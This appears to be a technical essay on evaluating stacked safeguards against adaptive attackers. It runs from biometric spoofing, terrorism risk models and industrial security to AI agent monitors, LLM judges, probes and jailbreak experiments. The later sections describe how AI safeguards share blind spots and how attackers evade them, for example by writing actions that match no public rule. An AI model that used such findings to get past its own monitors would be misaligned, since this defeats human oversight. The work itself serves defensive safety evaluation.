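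A fingerprint reader's false accept rate is a failure probability for one operational profile, in which ordinary people present their own fingers. A bank can learn little from it about a thief with a silicone copy of a customer's fingerprint. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against such copies, testers make several types of fake, called species, and report for each type the share that the system mistakes for the real thing. They also report how often the system wrongly flags genuine users.

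Suppose a fingerprint sensor misses 1% of fake fingers made of gelatine, 1% of silicone ones and 40% of latex ones. The average is 14% if the testers made equal numbers of each, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will use latex. That average depends on which materials the testers chose, while the 40% is useful to anyone worried about latex. Neither figure covers materials the testers didn't try.

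Many biometric systems combine two traits, which Momin says are commonly believed to make them intrinsically harder to fool with fakes. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju question this in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (2010), because a combined system has more points to attack and an intruder may get in by faking only some of the traits.

The second reason depends on how the system combines its evidence. In an invented example, genuine users average 0.8 on each of two traits and impostors average 0.2. The scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A trait passes if it scores above 0.5. One system adds the two scores and accepts totals above 1, while another requires both traits to pass.

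| System | Impostors accepted, no fake | Impostors accepted, perfect fake fingerprint | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint only | 0.13% | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Face only | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Sum of scores | 0.001% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Both must pass | 0.0002% | 0.13% | 0.27% |

By the usual measures, adding the fingerprint and face scores works much better than using either trait alone. But an attacker with a perfect fake fingerprint gets past the combined system half the time, because the high fingerprint score makes up for the low face score. The same attacker would almost never get past the face matcher alone. Requiring both traits to pass prevents this, but it also rejects far more genuine users.

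Published experiments support the general point, though a perfect fake is an extreme case. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues note that earlier work got past combined systems by faking a single trait, but assumed an exact replica. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulates fakes of varying quality. The simulated attacks made combined systems considerably more vulnerable, though these systems were still generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers.

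One remedy is to account for how easily an attacker can fake each trait. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju built this into two combination rules, which resisted fakes better than traditional rules did. The rules need a value for each trait's intrinsic security, which can't be obtained from error rates for zero-effort impostors. In *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge that people had so far assessed intrinsic security subjectively, with ratings such as low, medium and high.

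### Terrorism: attackers' choices as inputs or outputs

Biometric testers can report a figure for each type of fake without estimating how often criminals will use it. Governments find it harder to avoid such estimates when they divide a budget between threats. In 2004 a US presidential directive called for regular assessments of the biological weapons threat. The first, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

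The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step, from the decision to attack through the choice of agent and target to the number of casualties. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path and weighted the result by the consequences. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor, described the method as a direct extension of risk assessment for nuclear power plants. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices much as they would estimate the probability of a pump failure.

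DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government, to review the method. The review committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), objected to treating terrorists' decisions only as random variables. Terrorists watch the defences and adjust their tactics to exploit weaknesses, so the committee wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also rejected the way the model handled repeated attacks, because all the assumptions and parameter values would change after a first attack. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS corrected it.

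In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), five committee members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues, illustrate the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is not very strong by itself, since any one scenario among thousands may really be improbable. The better objection is that terrorists choose targets partly for the damage an attack would do, so probability and damage rise together. Suppose an attack on any of 99 targets would kill 10 people, and an attack on a hundredth would kill 1,000. An attacker who picks a target at random kills about 20 people on average, but one who wants to kill as many as possible picks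 the hundredth target and kills 1,000.

The committee proposed three kinds of model in which the attacker's choice follows from the attacker's aims:

- A decision tree treats the terrorists' actions as decisions, and matters such as whether they manage to acquire an agent as chance events. The model then finds the actions that best serve the terrorists' objectives.
- A three-level model has the defender invest first, in view of the attacker. The attacker picks the best response, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has provided. The defender looks for the investment that leaves the smallest loss after both later moves.
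- A game-theoretic model also lets each side respond to the other, but treats the consequences as random, to capture how much the outcomes could vary.

The committee wrote that probability theory suited the task and did not need to be replaced. It recommended using these models in addition to event trees.

DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also criticised the alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. Even after a decade of development, the US government's models could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists *expect*, which DHS did not have. This is a serious difficulty for the committee's proposals, because a model that computes the attacker's choice, instead of taking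 it as an input, needs new inputs about what the attacker wants and believes.

DHS also commissioned a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees were useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement them. The poll is weak evidence about the disputed assessment, because the experts commented on the methods in general and did not necessarily know how DHS had applied them. Three of the five who agreed had published terrorism analyses of this kind.

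The fullest defence came from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They write the risk as

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

and argue that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows. Analysts can therefore estimate the chance of an attack given the present defences, and estimate it again when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues see no fundamental difference here between terrorism and an engineered system.

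Stating probabilities as numbers at least exposes disagreements that words can hide. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, meant a 65% chance, but State Department readers had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had worked on it what probability they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

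### What the attacker knows

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives several invented cases in which Ezell and colleagues' approach goes wrong. In one, the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard, and so chooses the third. Any ranking the defender produces will therefore be wrong, because the attack ranked third will be the most likely.

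Secrecy would prevent that, but it would not prevent the problem in another of Brown and Cox's examples. An attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each plan. An analyst who works only from these probabilities predicts plan B and advises defending heavily against it.

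However, the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. If the attacker learns that B would fail, they switch to A. Brown and Cox's figures give the following expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker can't research either plan | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

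The heavy defence is better only if the attacker has no way to investigate. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can investigate can choose the light defence, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 in all three cases. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice, which minimises the greatest expected loss over the probabilities the defender cannot rule out.

They add that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since the attacker may find that neither would work and decide not to attack. Their own numbers don't support this if risk means expected deaths. Research lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but it raises the share of attacks that succeed from 60% to 100%, so the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

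Past success rates can also mislead. In another hypothetical example from Brown and Cox, the defender's records do not distinguish attacks by elite attackers from those by ordinary ones.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

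Type B is easier for both groups, and type A looks worse only because elite attackers have mostly used it. The defender would wrongly conclude that type A is the greater danger and strengthen the defences against it. If this pushes attackers towards type B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

Ezell and colleagues could answer that analysts should take the attacker's knowledge into account. In a later reply, Brown and Cox argue that asking analysts to do this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things they do not. But the examples are invented, so they show what can go wrong, not how often it does. Neither side reports testing its method against a record of real biological attacks, which have been very rare. Both sides accept that attack probabilities change with the defences, and both favour using several models. They mainly disagree about whether an expert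 can give a single number for the result of an attacker's reasoning when that reasoning draws on information the expert lacks.

Some decisions don't require that number. Suppose a countermeasure costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half of the $10 billion loss from each attack. It pays for itself if there would otherwise be more than one attack every five years. Officials then need to judge only whether attacks are more frequent than that and whether attackers would switch to other targets. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) also calls for weighing the benefits of airport security against its costs and the inconvenience to passengers.

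The attacker's reactions matter even more when defences are layered. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* models an attacker who faces several routes, each with a series of defences, and can switch routes as the defences change in strength. Defences planned without accounting for this switching can perform arbitrarily worse than defences that account for it.

### Industrial control: two scales for one machine

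Makers of industrial control systems use separate scales for accidents and attacks. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control and protection systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that rarely has to act, each level is a range for the average probability of failure on demand. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines its security levels by the kind of attacker the system should withstand.

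| Level | Safety: probability of failure on demand | Security: what the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

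Safety levels and security levels with the same number are not equivalent. A system at safety level 3 may have no protection against a deliberate attack, and nobody can convert security level 3 into a failure probability. Where an attack is reasonably foreseeable, IEC 61508 calls for a separate analysis of security threats instead of adding attacks to the failure probability. A manufacturer reaches a security level by meeting a list of technical requirements, so the level is partly a judgement that those requirements would stop the kind of attacker it covers. Safety levels also rest partly on judgement, because IEC 61508 relies heavily on prescribed development methods for software.

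The same redundant parts often have to provide both safety and security. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) analyses a controller for an electric motor, based on an industrial case from Siemens. Three sensors send encrypted readings over three wires, and the controller follows the majority, so an accidental fault in one channel does no harm. A saboteur needs the encryption keys of two channels to forge the readings, but a spy needs only one key to read them. The keys are fixed for the life of the machine, so an attacker could record some messages and spend years trying to break the encryption.

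Gashi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows of some flaw that reduces the number of possible keys to T, and can try t of them. The chance of finding one key is then t/T. If the three channels use different keys, the best strategy is to work on one channel until its key turns up and then move to another. Every wrong key that the attacker eliminates makes the next try on that channel more likely to succeed, so switching early wastes effort. For t up to T, the chance of finding two keys is about

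½ · (t/T)²

| Tries, as a share of T | Saboteur succeeds, one shared key | Saboteur succeeds, three different keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 200% | 100% | 100% |

Different keys protect well against an attacker who can search only a small part of the key space, but much less against one who can search all of it. They do not reduce secrecy, because a spy still has to find one key, so the conflict between secrecy and protection from forgery does not arise here. Practitioners routinely take that conflict for granted, but Gashi and colleagues had found no earlier mathematical analysis of it.

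The result also qualifies the earlier point that an attacker who can work through layers one at a time needs the sum of the tries each layer takes. Finding two keys does take twice as many tries on average as finding one, but when the attacker has few tries, the chance of success falls roughly exponentially with the number of layers. The two safeguards in the earlier example each let through one random try in a thousand. An attacker who can work on them separately but has only 100 tries has about a 0.5% chance of getting past both. This is about 50 times the chance of a blind attacker with the same number of tries, but far below the 10% chance of getting past one safeguard alone. How much redundancy helps therefore depends on how many tries the attacker has, which a failure probability per demand does not include.

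The calculation is valid because the designers choose the keys at random and independently. Gashi and colleagues warn that finding one key might make the next easier to find, and that unjustified assumptions of independence are a critical weakness in many analyses of redundancy.

They also consider a worse threat, in which the encryption product has a fatal flaw that only the attacker knows about. The designers can buy from several suppliers but can't tell which products are flawed. Suppose one of the five products on the market is flawed. If all three channels use the same randomly chosen product, there is a 20% chance that a saboteur can take control and that a spy can read the messages. With three different products, the saboteur can never control a majority of the channels. But the spy's chance rises to 60%, because the system uses three of the five products and a flaw in any one of them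 is enough to leak the messages.

In this model, using two products is worse than using one. When two channels share a product, the saboteur's chance of success stays at 20% but the spy's rises to 40%. Three products are better than one if sabotage would do more than twice as much damage as a leak. That threshold rises to eight times if three of seven products on the market are flawed. It depends on how many products have flaws known only to the attacker, and Gashi and colleagues consider estimating such quantities the most important research problem in security assessment.

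### Software variants: a guarantee for one class of attack

Buying from different suppliers only makes shared flaws less likely. *N-Variant Systems* (2006), by Benjamin Cox, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Virginia, proposes a way to rule out some shared failures. Its co-authors include John Knight, whose experiment with 27 program versions had found so many coincident failures. Instead of having separate teams write the program, they make variants of a single program that differ in a property that a particular class of attack depends on.

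A replicator sends every input to all the variants, and a monitor compares their behaviour. The variants act alike on normal inputs, so if they differ, the monitor treats this as an attack and stops them.

Many attacks overwrite a memory address stored in a program so that the program jumps to a location the attacker chose. In a system with two variants, the designers can let one use only addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. The attacker has to put a specific address into the input, and both variants receive the same input, so the address is invalid in at least one of them. That variant crashes when it tries to use the address, and the monitor detects the crash. A similar scheme puts a different tag on every machine instruction in each variant, so injected code can't have the right tag for both.

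An attacker who knows all of this still cannot get around the scheme, because it contains no secret. Within the class of attacks that the scheme covers, the joint failure region is empty, so the worst-case failure probability is 0. This is the strictest form of tailored diversity, and it relies on a proof instead of measured miss rates.

The guarantee is narrow, however. An attacker who overwrites only the last part of an address leaves its first digit unchanged, which may affect both variants in the same way. An attacker may not need an address at all to change other data in memory. If the original program fails to check a password, every variant has the same flaw. The proof also assumes that the replicator and the monitor work correctly and are safe from attack.

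A detected attack still stops the service, so an attacker who only wants to cause an outage can do so by triggering the alarm. Gashi and colleagues describe the same weakness in a pair of channels that shuts down when the two disagree, because an attacker can stop the system by breaking either channel. In a protection system where any channel can shut down a plant, an attacker can cause a needless shutdown by breaking one channel, but has to break all of them to prevent a shutdown.

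### Common ground and differences

All of these approaches except the DHS assessment use accident-style probabilities only for accidents or chance errors. For attacks, they first specify what the attacker does or has, whether that is a type of fake, a level of skill and resources, or a kind of memory attack. They can then often give a probability for the specified attack. For example, a tester can measure how often a sensor accepts latex fingers, and Gashi and colleagues can calculate the odds of finding a key in a given number of tries.

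The fields differ in how firmly they can support a claim about a specified attack. Claims about N-variant systems rest on a proof, and claims about biometric sensors rest on tests with a sample of fakes made by particular people. Claims based on a security level depend on whether the level's list of requirements fits the attacker the level describes. The fields also differ in whether they need to know how often attacks will happen. A bank can reject a sensor that accepts 40% of latex fingers without forecasting how many thieves will make one. DHS had to compare 28 agents to divide funding among defenses against them, so it had to consider which ones terrorists would choose.

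None of the four fields has a general way to show that its list of attacks is complete. A fake made of a new material can defeat a sensor that passed every test, and an attack that needs no memory address can get past variants that differ only in their addresses.

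## Measurements on fixed sets of attacks

In the simplest experiment on a stack of safeguards, researchers run every safeguard on a set of harmful inputs and count the misses. Nobody rewrites an input after seeing how a safeguard responded. Because all the safeguards receive the same inputs, the researchers can count joint misses directly instead of estimating the covariance.

Testing on a fixed set of attacks is the closest AI counterpart to running simulated demands on a reactor's shutdown software. The main difference is where the inputs come from. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) distinguishes operational testing, which samples inputs from the operational profile, from directed testing, which typically ignores the profile. A test set with fifty examples from each of six categories is directed, since real inputs aren't evenly split across the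 categories. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that people who read a classifier's test accuracy as its reliability assume that the test set represents the operational profile. This assumption may be false, because developers usually balance the categories in their data.

### One rule layer and four judges

Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) applies this design to AI agents, which run commands, change files and send data over the internet. A demand here is a dangerous action that an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, and the safeguards must stop it before it runs. The set has 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the safeguards should block.

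One safeguard is a list of 174 text patterns from a program that *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) described earlier. The other four are language models that read the action and give a verdict: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The table compares two of the possible pairs.

| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| First layer misses | 75 of 560 (13.4%) | 59 of 560 (10.5%) |
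| Second layer misses | 59 of 560 (10.5%) | 59 of 560 (10.5%) |
| Joint misses if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Actual joint misses | 7 of 560 (1.3%) | 29 of 560 (5.2%) |

Opus missed 9% of the actions that the rules missed and 11% of those they caught, so knowing whether the rules missed an action would hardly help predict whether Opus would miss it. Knowing whether Haiku missed it would help much more, because Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed but only 6% of those that Haiku caught.

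To put such results on one scale, Yang converts them into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate if each missed at the pair's typical rate. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the individual rates, √(p_A · p_B) for a pair, and the number of layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n = 4.38 / 2.13, or about 2.1. For Haiku and Opus, n = 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3. A pair scores exactly 2 if its joint miss rate equals the product of the two layers' miss rates. If the weaker layer also misses every attack that the better layer misses, the pair scores 1 when their miss rates are equal and slightly more when they differ.

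The scale measures how much the layers' misses overlap, not how strong the layers are. Two layers that each miss half of all attacks independently also score 2, although a quarter of attacks get past both. On Yang's data, the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge score between 1.8 and 2.1, and the six pairs of judges score between 1.2 and 1.6.

A score near 2 does not show that the rules and a judge are independent. With only seven joint misses, the 95% interval for the score of the rules and Opus runs from 1.7 to 2.5, which corresponds to joint miss rates between 2.6% and 0.5%. To pass a formal test that Yang also set, a miss by one layer had to change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs passed, mostly because the data were too sparse to decide.

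### What a new layer adds

Developers usually report how well a safeguard performs alone. To test whether that performance predicts how much the safeguard adds to a stack, Yang took three of the four judges, listed the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of these a further layer caught. The table gives totals over the four possible sets of three judges.

| Added layer | Misses alone | Additional catches |
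|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average miss rate) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

On its own, the rule layer misses about the same share of actions as a fourth judge, but adding it to the other three judges yields nearly four times as many new catches as adding the fourth judge. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges were already stopping the actions that the new rules caught. The crude blocklist, which misses six actions in seven, still caught a few that three judges had missed.

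The benefit of a new layer is the existing stack's joint miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the new layer catches. The new layer's solo accuracy is an average over all the dangerous actions, most of which the stack already stops. A developer can therefore make real progress on one safeguard, using examples that the other safeguards handle well, without making the stack any safer.

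Each layer also produces false refusals. Haiku raised a false alarm on 18 of the 379 harmless actions and Opus on 16. If either can stop an action, the pair stops between 18 and 34 harmless actions. The total is lower when they share more false alarms, so overlap is an advantage here.

### When a safeguard asks a human

Each safeguard could return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review, which passes the action to a human. GPT-5.5 chose review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other layers did. If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was easily the best judge. Its miss rate rises to an unremarkable 9.8% if review counts as a miss, as in the table of added layers.

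Yang found five conclusions that depended on whether a request for review counted as a catch or a miss, and counting it as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges appeared to stop 21 more actions, but GPT-5.5 had only asked for a review of 8 of them. The apparent benefit of combining judges from different companies also halved when review counted as a miss.

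Which count is right depends on the people who receive the escalations. If they stop a share h of the escalated actions, GPT-5.5's miss rate is

(8 + 47 · (1−h)) / 560

which gives 5.6% if they stop half. Yang's study had no human reviewers and so could not measure h. A developer who reports a failure rate for a safeguard like this is partly reporting on its reviewers, and would need to test them too, at the workload they will have in practice.

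### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, or because they share a blind spot, perhaps from similar training. A judge built on different principles might cover a shared blind spot, but recognising the danger in an action that looks harmless to everyone may require more information, such as what the agent did earlier.

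Switching to another company's model made little difference in Yang's data. A DeepSeek judge paired with GPT-5.5 was worth about 1.3 layers, the same as two Claude models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap among 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Using layers from different vendors, as Eslamimehr recommends, may still protect against other common causes of failure, such as an outage, but these results give little reason to expect the layers' errors to be independent.

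To separate difficulty from shared blind spots, Yang scored each action by how many layers outside the pair had missed it, then compared the pair's misses among actions with the same score. Any remaining overlap can't be due to difficulty as measured by that score. When the score came from the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered that share to 32%. Counting review as a miss raised these figures to 62% and 48%.

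The measure of difficulty comes from the same kinds of systems as the pair under study. If all four judges share a blind spot, the other two will also miss those actions, and the analysis will count the blind spot as difficulty. Adding the rules creates the opposite problem, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges.

Studies that measured difficulty in other ways got very different results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. By a related measure of overlap, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and this explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards against jailbreaks and measured difficulty by how easily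 an unprotected model produced the harmful answer. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between safeguards, counting only pairs that did not include the strongest one, a separate classifier. The tasks and the quantities differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. None of the three studies has a measure of difficulty that is clearly the right one, so a developer cannot use them to work out how much of the overlap a differently built judge would remove.

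### New inputs without an attacker

The rule layer's miss rate of 13.4% is an average over three collections, and it hides a large difference between them.

| Collection | Relation to the rules | Rule layer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Yang tuned the rules on it | 8 of 129 (6.2%) |
| Independent | Yang's team added rules after seeing misses | 21 of 344 (6.1%) |
| Outside | Covers cloud accounts, software pipelines and other areas the rules do not target | 46 of 87 (52.9%) |

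Only the outside collection is strictly a fixed attack set, since its cases did not influence the rules. If the 6.1% miss rate (21 misses in 344) were the probability of failure on demand, the expected number of misses among the collection's 87 dangerous actions would be about five. The actual number was 46, or 53%. The usual confidence interval around the 6.1% runs only from about 4% to 9%, because it accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for a change in what is being sampled.

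But the judges happened to do well on the actions that the rules handled poorly. Opus missed only one of these 87 actions, and the rules missed that one too, so the pair's joint miss rate was about 1.1% on the outside collection, compared with 1.3% on the other two together.

The score of 2.1 for the rules and Opus also depends on how well the judges do on the outside collection. Leaving that collection out lowers the score to about 1.8 with the same verdicts, and weighting it to make up half of all dangerous actions raises the score to about 2.3.

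Judges don't always make up for the weaknesses of rules. Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell scripts collected by another research team. Of 558 scripts, the rules failed to stop 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On these scripts, the failures of the rules and a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found an even larger shift with activation probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on similar requests inside very long prompts full of code.

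| Safeguard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% |
| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% |

On short attacks, the attention probe looks about as good as the judge. A developer who saw only those results would have had no reason to prefer the redesigned probe, which looks for the most suspicious stretch of a prompt instead of combining evidence across its whole length. The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a brief harmful request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of words. The researchers had thought to test the shift to long prompts, and the redesign fixed the failure there.

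Scores on public test sets can also be too high because developers have trained on similar material. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten publicly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate one, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91% of the prompts from public collections correctly but only 34% of 145 newly written ones. An IBM model scored 56% on the public prompts and 50% on the new ones. Young wrote the new prompts to look like ordinary business or research requests, so they may be unusually hard, and the study doesn't show whether the drop came from training on the test material or from the change in style. In either case, a buyer who relied on the public scores would have chosen Qwen3Guard-8B, which did worse than the IBM model on the new prompts.

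### A probe and a classifier at Anthropic

Yang's results suggest combining safeguards that work in different ways. Anthropic has evidence for this from misuse safeguards closer to the ones it deploys. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation, and a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers set every safeguard to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so none could look better simply by refusing more.

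The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below the rate for either one alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores reduced the rate only modestly. The probe also requires almost no extra computation, since it reuses calculations the main model already made.

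This supports pairing a probe with a classifier, but the evidence has limits. Cunningham and colleagues correlated the safeguards' rankings of all the exchanges, and the correlation among misses may be different. They also chose the weights for the average on the same exchanges they used to measure success, although equal weights did almost as well. The recordings may also favour the probe. Anthropic's earlier systems relied on external classifiers, and if the red-teamers were working against those, they would have kept the tricks that fool external classifiers and had no reason to look for tricks that fool the probe.

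How the scores are combined also matters. Averaging has the same weakness as adding up biometric scores, since a very low score from one safeguard can cancel a high score from the other. Anthropic's production system first uses the probe alone to select suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, and sends only those to the external classifier. An exchange the probe doesn't select never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have given it a high score. Anthropic tested this combined system separately with live red-teamers.

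### Choosing layers and claiming reliability

Fixed sets are useful for choosing between designs because comparisons tend to be more stable than the miss rates behind them. Yang reran the Claude judges with older versions of the models. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 76. Yet with review counted as a miss, pairs of judges still scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rules paired with a judge still scored between 1.9 and 2.2. A developer can reasonably conclude that a second language-model judge will add less than a competent safeguard of another kind. The joint misses also provide the examples a developer needs for tailored diversity.

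Yang's records also show that the system under test can easily change unintentionally, in which case the failure rate combines results from two systems. In 50 of 112 batches, the answers came from a different version of Opus than the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was in the field that records the model's version.

The design that misses fewer attacks in a fixed set may miss more when an attacker adapts to it. In Yang's study, the rules and Opus had a joint miss rate of 1.3%, compared with 5.2% for Haiku and Opus. But the rules are public, and somebody who knows them can write an action that matches none. If this makes the action neither easier nor harder for Opus to recognise, the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus rises to about 10%, which is Opus's own miss rate. That is about twice the rate for Haiku and Opus, before the attacker has tried to fool either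 model.

The collections are also too small to support strong reliability claims, even about inputs like those they contain. On the internal collection, none of the 129 dangerous actions was missed by both the rules and a judge, whichever judge was used. By the formula for tests without failures, this supports a pfd below about 3.5% at 99% confidence, a bound far above 10⁻³.

More data of the same kind would narrow the estimate, but Yang says that such results "bound nothing about an attacker who targets the joint miss set", meaning the actions that every safeguard misses. A fixed set of attacks can still show that such actions exist. Two of the 560 dangerous actions got past the rules and all four judges.

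## Experiments in which the attacker adapts

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, some actions got past every layer even though no one was searching for actions that would. An adaptive attacker searches for them, using the safeguards' response to each attempt to choose the next. In experiments with such attackers, the failure rate depends on who the attacker is, what access they have and how long they keep trying.

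### Three ways to fail together

The obvious way to find out whether two safeguards share weaknesses is to attack each one separately, record which harmful goals the attacker reached, and compare the two lists. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this measures only the first of three different quantities:

- whether the same harmful goals are reachable past each safeguard, when the attacker can write new prompts for each
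- whether both safeguards miss the same prompt
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Safeguard A blocks every prompt longer than 100 words, safeguard B blocks every prompt shorter than 50, and the model answers any prompt that reaches it. An attacker who faces only A happens to use 20-word prompts and reaches every goal. Against B alone, the attacker reaches every goal with 200-word prompts. The two lists of goals are identical, but none of these prompts gets past both safeguards. An attacker who faces A and B together soon tries 70-word prompts and again reaches every goal. If B instead blocked every prompt shorter than 150 words, the separate attacks would give the same results, but no prompt would get past both safeguards.

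The covariance formula describes only the second quantity. A developer worried about attackers needs the third, and can measure it only by attacking the whole stack.

### Seven safeguards, each attacked alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to manipulate. They chose a weak model so that there would be failures to compare. They then repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size and age that refuses much more often.

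For each safeguard, an automated attacker tried to make the model produce 100 harmful behaviours from a public collection, in three separate runs. The attacker was given the identity of the safeguard, could check whether a prompt would pass, and could read the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. It tried a median of 720 prompts per behaviour. A second, different kind of automated attacker had the same access but tried only 24.

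The table gives the results on Vicuna. The last column is the share of harmless requests that got no answer, out of 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | First attacker succeeds | Second attacker succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd strings | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
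| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Searches against a safeguard started from prompts produced by the search on the model without a safeguard, so they had more tries in total. A rate slightly above 74% therefore does not mean the safeguard helped the attacker.

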